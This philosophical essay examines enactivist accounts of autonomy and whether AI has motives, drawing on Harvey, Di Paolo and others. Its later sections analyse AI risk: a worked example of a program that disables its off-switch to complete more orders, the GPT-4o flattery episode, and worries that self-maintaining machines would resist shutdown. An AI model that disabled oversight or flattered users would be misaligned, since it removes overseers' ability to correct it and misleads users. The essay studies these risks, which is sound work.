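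He then proposed a weaker version of autopoiesis, which he called "Autopoiesis-Lite" because it also covers cyclones. A cyclone keeps its pattern while air and water pass through it. It survives some disturbances but not others, and nobody outside it sets its boundaries or keeps it going. Harvey concludes that an observer can legitimately talk about what threatens a cyclone, even though physics can describe everything that happens to it. He compares this with a doctor, who can explain either what a drug will do or why a patient who wants to get well should take it.

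Harvey doesn't require full self-production before things can be good or bad for something. Autopoietic theory is stricter and excludes cyclones, because it requires a system to maintain its own boundary. Di Paolo and Iizuka are also stricter than Harvey. They accept that a ring of chemical reactions, each producing what another needs, can be operationally closed, meaning its processes sustain one another. But they think a self-built physical body supports talk of behaviour and agency in a way that such a ring doesn't.

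They differ most clearly on adaptivity. A cyclone weakens over land because it loses the warm water that feeds it, and it does nothing to avoid the coast. It isn't an agent by the 2009 conditions for agency, and Harvey doesn't call it one either. He calls it a "proto-organism", finds it too boring to count as alive, and says it lacks a history that makes a difference to it, such as the one a living thing carries in its DNA. But he allows that land is a threat to the cyclone, whereas on Di Paolo's account nothing can be a threat to a system unless the system responds to its own decline.

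Harvey is equally lenient about robots. He suggests, expecting controversy, that evolved robots partly satisfy Autopoiesis-Lite. The physical robot doesn't produce itself as an individual, but within the experiment, the behavioural habits that survive from one generation to the next do produce themselves. Enactivists also think habits can form an identity, but they mean the habits of one creature during its life. In Barandiaran and Almendros's example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to write her sentences correctly because of who she has become through writing and thinking. An enactivist could reply that the experimenter's score determines which of the robots' habits survive.

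Harvey accepts "as-if" descriptions of robots that engineers have designed by hand. He says we can meaningfully discuss such a robot's cognition even if the description depends on what its designers intended. Di Paolo and Iizuka, however, reject the idea that autonomy is merely a convenient way of talking. They follow the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that we can recognise purpose in other living things because we are alive ourselves. For enactivists, whether a robot has concerns depends on how it is organised, while Harvey asks when the language of concerns is appropriate and allows it to be partly metaphorical.

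### Where does the agency come from?

Enactivists define autonomy by a circle of processes that sustain each other, and Harvey thinks people often misunderstand such circles. In the title of his 2018 commentary, "Misunderstood circular causation", he asks both what stabilises the daisies and "Who implements autonomy?" This suggests he thinks an autonomous system needs no implementer, just as Daisyworld needs no gardener.

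In the article about Stewart, Harvey objects to the prefix "self-" in words like "self-maintaining" because it implies that the agency is inside the system, when the interplay of internal and external processes explains why a cyclone persists. Di Paolo and Iizuka would accept part of this. They say that a self-sustaining system also needs outside conditions, deny that autonomy is a matter of internal rather than external control, and do not intend any mysterious life force.

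Still, the 2009 definition requires the agent to be the source of its actions. Harvey makes his remark about cyclones while discussing what they have in common with organisms. If the remark applies to organisms too, it conflicts with at least a simple reading of that requirement. The enactivist can answer that asymmetry concerns regulation. Both the bacterium and the sugar contribute to the bacterium's path, but only the bacterium adjusts the relationship between them. A cyclone does nothing comparable, so Harvey's remark doesn't refute this answer.

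Another dispute is about where a living being ends. Extended enactivists claim that living beings are autopoietic systems that reach beyond the organism's spatial boundary. Mario Villalobos and Pablo Razeto-Barry reply in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (2020) that this misreads the theory's definition, and they propose a version that gives the body a larger role. Harvey discussed an article of theirs in his commentary "Habeas Corpus: the ins and outs of autopoiesis" (2019). In his article on Stewart, he rejects the related claim that the mind extends into the environment, but for a more general reason. He thinks minds have relationships with distant things but no location, just as "east" is a direction although there is no East Pole. He therefore disagrees with enactivists who accept an extended mind, though he calls enactivism itself sound.

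Harvey expects to lose enactivist support on a different point. He argues that a scientist who describes an organism among material objects is describing those objects as humans experience them, and shouldn't assume that the organism encounters the same ones. He uses the story of Flatland, whose inhabitants live on a plane. When a sphere passes through the plane, they see a dot grow into a circle, then shrink and vanish, but they never encounter a sphere. Di Paolo and Iizuka also say that cognitive systems bring about a world of their own, so the disagreement may be smaller than Harvey expects.

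### Could a machine meet the conditions?

Anne Sophie Meincke objected to this family of theories in "Bio-agency and the Possibility of Artificial Agents" (2018). Some theorists had argued that robots can't be agents because agency requires metabolism. Meincke replied that they were reasoning from agency as we know it to agency as it could be. Every agent studied so far may metabolise, but this could be an accident of how agents arose on Earth, and she found no evidence or conceptual argument to show otherwise.

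Her objection is strongest against the San Sebastián group around the philosopher Alvaro Moreno. According to Froese and Di Paolo, the group argued that robots are made of inert parts, whereas a cell's molecules are active from the start. It also argued that autonomy in the group's basic sense can arise only from complex chemistry. Froese and Di Paolo answer that metabolism is only one form of constitutive autonomy. A nervous system might sustain an identity in its own patterns of activity, even though metabolism keeps its cells alive.

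Di Paolo and Iizuka likewise see no contradiction in building an autonomous system. The designer would have to provide the right materials and conditions and let the system form itself. Froese and Di Paolo tried a version of this in simulation. They used selection to search for a medium in which a self-sustaining individual might form, rather than to evolve an agent directly. Their model didn't meet all their criteria. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Tom Ziemke turned the requirements into design principles: an artificial agent must generate its own identity and actively regulate its interactions in relation to its own limits. They thought a body and a loop between sensors and motors were not enough.

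This reply gives up metabolism but keeps self-production, so it still faces a version of Meincke's question, namely why an agent must make itself. Di Paolo and Iizuka answer that a system that plays no part in shaping its own organisation is like a train on rails, because however much it adapts, it will eventually meet a limit that someone else imposed. But animals also inherit limits they did not shape. The enactivists need only some of a system's limits to come from its own activity, and a machine that learns for long enough might meet that requirement without ever building a body. It would still lack precariousness, and the enactivist case is stronger when it rests on precariousness, because that explains why the outcome should matter to the machine at all.

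### Neither agents nor tools

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents but think "tool" is too weak a description. In the version published in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences* in 2025, they call a model such as ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton carries out operations without supervision but can't define its own identity or norms. This one was trained on an enormous body of text written by people with purposes, and further training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable. Its writing can therefore have the structure of purposeful writing without the model having a purpose of its own.

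Barandiaran and Almendros reject the word "tool" mainly because of what happens when someone writes with a model. A notebook stores what its owner has already thought, but a model can suggest the rest of a sentence while the writer is still forming the thought, and she may accept the suggestion as what she meant. They call this "midtended" agency, because the intention takes shape somewhere between the person and the machine. The person remains the only autonomous agent, but the model has helped to determine what she intends.

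They leave open whether digital systems might become agents. Matter produced agents once it was organised in the right way, and they see no reason to rule out something similar in very large computations, though size alone wouldn't be enough. They also suggest that the lack of agency in current models may be a safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms might adopt ours but could also revolt.

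## Can a machine have motives or a mind, and does AI have them today?

Harvey has long thought that machines can have minds in most senses of the word. In *No Hard Feelings*, a talk about whether an evolved robot would care about anything, Harvey (2012) saw no barrier in principle to building or evolving any ability that one can define objectively and test, including goal-seeking, learning, memory, communication and several kinds of awareness. He excepted the subjective feel of experience, which he considers a problem of language rather than engineering. Yet in 2024 he wrote that AI has so far produced tools with no motivations of their own. These positions are compatible only if having a motive requires more than passing a test for goal-seeking.

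### The smoke alarm and the sunset

Harvey thinks "conscious" has a huge number of meanings, which he numbers. In a comment posted after the talk, he says a smoke alarm is conscious_00378 of smoke but not conscious_00679 of time, while an alarm clock is the reverse. Buyers can test for these properties and return a faulty alarm. Animals, flowers and bacteria have many such properties, and robots could have them too. He marks one remaining sense, the one in which somebody enjoys a red sunset, with an asterisk instead of a number. He says no operational test can detect it, so it is meaningless to try to build it into a robot or to discuss whether a horse or a dog has it.

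He was answering the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. In *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (National Humanities Center, 2011), Harnad describes the common division between an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to explain what people and animals can do. It is easy in the sense that cognitive science has no reason to expect to fail at it, since researchers can design a robot that does everything a person does and see which mechanism works. The hard problem is to explain how anyone can feel. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that this problem remains however much we learn about the brain, because we can always imagine the same physical process happening without any experience.

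Harvey replies that the hard problem comes from a confusion about words, and illustrates this with an old joke. No horse has two tails, and a horse has one more tail than no horse, so a horse has three tails. The joke treats "no horse" as the name of an animal. Harvey thinks people make a similar mistake when they treat experience as a thing. In a draft of his chapter *Evolving Robot Consciousness* (2002), he says that experience doesn't exist the way apples and electric charge do. In his view, experience comes first, and we construct apples and charge from it to make sense of the world. If he is right, looking for experience among the physical parts of a brain or a robot is a mistake.

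One commenter on the talk pointed out that logicians can show exactly where the horse argument goes wrong, and doubted that experience could be explained away in a similar way. Another cited the philosopher John Searle's distinction between two senses of "subjective". A toothache exists only for the person who has it, but it is still a fact that she has one, and a dentist can be right or wrong about it. This second objection is stronger, because Harvey moves from "no test can detect it" to "it is meaningless to discuss it". That step needs the principle that a statement means nothing unless someone can test it, which most philosophers have given up.

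Suppose a vet has paralysed a dog for surgery but given it too little anaesthetic. The dog lies still, and whether it is in pain seems a meaningful and urgent question. Harvey could say that the vet can test for numbered kinds of consciousness by measuring the dog's heart rate and brain activity. But the vet takes these measurements because they suggest whether the dog is in pain.

Harvey's draft also says that for people to regard a robot as conscious in the sense with the asterisk, its behaviour would have to be complex enough and similar enough to ours. The rest is "merely a change of attitude in us, the observers". Barandiaran (2001), in *What is (it like) to be a Hard Problem?*, an essay for a Sussex seminar, objected that his own attitude to his teddy bear doesn't make the bear conscious. He agreed that the hard problem disappears on inspection, and compared it with solidity, where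 nothing remains to explain once physicists have shown how a material's microstructure makes it solid. But he thought that a system's organisation has to justify the attitude, and that behaviour alone can't.

The comparison with solidity assumes too much, because being solid means behaving in a certain way under pressure, and Harnad denies that feeling is a kind of behaviour. The point about the teddy bear is sound, and it also applies to motives. We can test whether a robot keeps seeking something when obstacles get in its way, and many AI systems already pass such tests. Harvey considers it meaningless to ask whether anything feels important to the robot. So when he denies that AI has motivations, he must be using the word in a third sense, most likely one based on his contrast between an agent's concerns and its designer's.

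### Tools that "could not care less"

Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, surveys about a century of AI and draws a conclusion about existential risk, here the fear that robots will take over. The argument has five steps:

1. Technical methods in AI fall broadly into two camps. GOFAI takes its inspiration from computation, and the cybernetic camp, which relies on feedback and adaptation, takes its inspiration from artificial life.
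2. The cybernetic approach made possible the advances in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) that lie behind today's AI.
3. A similar divide, which people have failed to recognise, runs through the way they frame AI's problems. The framing has so far been overwhelmingly GOFAI's, so developers have made tools for humans to use.
4. These tools have no agency or motivations of their own.
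5. We may therefore blame the risks exclusively on human users, because the robots "could not care less".

The first two steps are history, and they don't explain why deep learning shouldn't produce motives. Deep learning relies on neural networks and adaptation, as Harvey's own robots did, and he thinks such methods can produce real cognitive abilities. The answer, in the third step, is that the method is separate from the purpose, so a developer can use methods inspired by living things and still build a tool.

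The conclusion depends on the fourth step, and there are several possible reasons for accepting that step. That most AI systems have no body is a weak reason, because Harvey's conclusion is about robots, which have bodies, and the gantry robot had a body but no wants.

Mortality is a better candidate for the reason AI lacks motives. The word appears in the article's subtitle and in the title of Harvey's conference paper of the same year, "AI, Mortality and Existential Risk". The idea also fits his earlier view that talk of goals and desires suits creatures whose primary goal is survival. Software seems to have little to lose, since an operator can pause a program, restore it from a backup or run a thousand copies. *Mortal Machines* (2025), a workshop paper, is about what mortality means for such processes. But the possibility of ending permanently can't be enough to give something motives,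 because a light bulb can burn out permanently and has none. A system would also have to act to prevent its own end. If mortality is the reason, AI lacks motives because of how it is currently engineered, and someone could change that by building a machine that has no backup and must keep itself running.

Harvey's most explicit reason is that developers have made tools. This alone proves little, because the purpose people have for a thing doesn't determine what it is like, as the dairy cow's hunger showed. The same point appears in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and is the subject of a 2024 chapter by Harvey. In the play, a factory makes artificial workers as cheap labour. One of its scientists secretly makes some of them more like people, and the robots rise up and kill almost everyone.

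The argument is strongest if it combines the last two reasons. Suppose a system has motives of its own only if it has something to lose and acts to keep it. Today's AI would then lack motives because it has nothing to lose. Developers built it that way because they wanted tools and had no reason to give it anything to lose. Harvey doesn't put the argument this way, but it agrees with what he says elsewhere.

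Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, reach a similar conclusion about current AI by a different argument. They define basic agency as goal-directed action that responds to the surroundings, and they think a bacterium has it. They argue that current AI systems lack it because they optimise outcomes that someone else specified and don't learn from experience in real time. Full autonomy, in their view, also requires an agent to reflect on its values and be able to revise them. In this respect they compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression and took on the values others imposed.

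That comparison weakens their argument. A person with such an upbringing may not be fully autonomous, but she still wants things. The bacterium didn't choose its goal either. A goal can therefore come from outside a system and still belong to it, so Formosa and colleagues need another difference, such as the fact that the bacterium dies if it doesn't eat. The point about learning is also weaker than it was. A current model's connection strengths usually stay fixed while people use it, but within a single task it can try one approach and switch to another when the first fails.

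Formosa and colleagues don't rule out future machines with a limited form of moral agency, and they think such machines might not need consciousness. Harvey would presumably agree that agency doesn't depend on solving the hard problem of consciousness.

### Harm without caring

Even if Harvey is right that no AI system has motives, AI could still be dangerous in ways its users never intended. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, complained that AI researchers had borrowed words such as "goal" and "agent" from conscious human experience and left their meaning unclear. A goal can be something a system cares about, or just the outcome its choices tend to produce. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the second sense, and it will take its opponent's queen without caring whether it wins.

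Imagine a program that a company has told to process 100 orders. It ranks plans by how many orders each would complete on average. There is a 10% chance that an operator will switch it off before it starts, in which case it completes none. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to complete

$$0.9 \times 100 = 90$$

orders. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as one order, it completes 99. It therefore disables the switch. Nothing in the calculation gives any value to the program's survival. Many other tasks would give the same result, because a system that has been switched off can't complete them. The example does assume that the program is able to disable the switch and that nobody made interference count against a plan.

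It would be odd to blame the user, who only wanted some orders processed. If a car's brakes fail because of a design fault, we blame the manufacturer, not the driver. Harvey may intend "users" to include the developers, in which case his conclusion about blame could still hold, since only people can be responsible. But we can't infer from this how likely the harm is.

Training can also produce tendencies that nobody intended. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a high score. The company said that it had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers.

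Users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down weren't asking for flattery, so the GPT-4o episode counts against blaming users alone. It supports Harvey in another respect, because people chose the scores, released the update and withdrew it. Training gave GPT-4o a disposition to write what people rate highly, much as selection gave the gantry robot a disposition to approach triangles, but the episode doesn't show that approval matters to the model.

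Such dispositions matter more as models do more without supervision. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that the best public model could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled human about an hour. The length of task that models could complete at that rate had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it has since risen well beyond an hour. A model doing a long task has to choose many intermediate steps that nobody specified, so it has more chances to take a step like disabling the switch. But the length of a task is poor evidence of a motive, since an autopilot can hold a ship on course for weeks.

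### Should machines have something to lose?

In *R.U.R.*, the factory's scientists want to give the robots a sense of pain so they stop damaging their hands in the machinery. Researchers now disagree about a similar proposal. If current AI has no motives because it has nothing to lose, engineers could try to give it something to lose.

In a 2025 paper, Hossaini sees self-maintaining machines as the danger. One possible reason for worry is that they would be harder to make safe than the order-processing program, which its developers could correct by heavily penalizing plans that interfere with the switch. A machine built to keep itself running would have a reason to resist being switched off whatever its task was, and its developers could remove that reason only by removing the self-maintenance.

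Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, argue that vulnerability and mortality could make machines more trustworthy. They call an agent mortal if it can enter states it can't recover from and nobody will reset it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a simulated robot that falls off a cliff starts again. A vulnerable agent can also suffer damage to its sensors, its motors or the policy it uses to choose actions. Such an agent has to avoid the states that would end it, and the researchers think the best way to do this over a long period is to keep as many options open as possible.

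They measure these options by empowerment, a quantity from information theory. Its usual definition is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is the state that follows. The mutual information $I$ measures, in bits, how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a)$ on the actions. If a robot has eight actions and each reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If damage leaves it able to reach only two different states, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. A dead robot has an empowerment of zero because it cannot affect which state follows.

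This seems likely to produce a machine that seeks power, so Christov-Moore and colleagues give two reasons why it might care about others. First, other agents affect which options remain open to it. A care robot and a nurse can achieve things together that neither could achieve alone, so the robot has a reason to keep the nurse able to act. Second, a vulnerable machine doesn't perfectly control even its own body, so it can't define itself as whatever it controls. It may instead define itself as whatever coordinates reliably with it, which could include a dependable partner. They outline a way to study these ideas with reinforcement learning.

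The first reason makes care depend on usefulness. Farmers keep their hens alive because they need them, but give them few options. A machine that depended on people might treat them the same way. Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that an agent can gain in the short term by restricting others, but reply that this frequently backfires in an open-ended world because it narrows the possibilities for everyone. It may not always backfire, though, and a machine much stronger than the people around it could be an exception.

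Living things don't show that mortality reliably leads to care, either. Most fish leave their eggs unguarded, though they are as mortal as any mammal. Christov-Moore and colleagues claim only that shared vulnerability can lead to care, which the fish don't contradict. But a developer who gave a machine something to lose would be giving it a reason to protect itself from the start, while relying on care to develop. Harvey's argument also wouldn't apply to such a machine, since he could no longer say that it couldn't care less.
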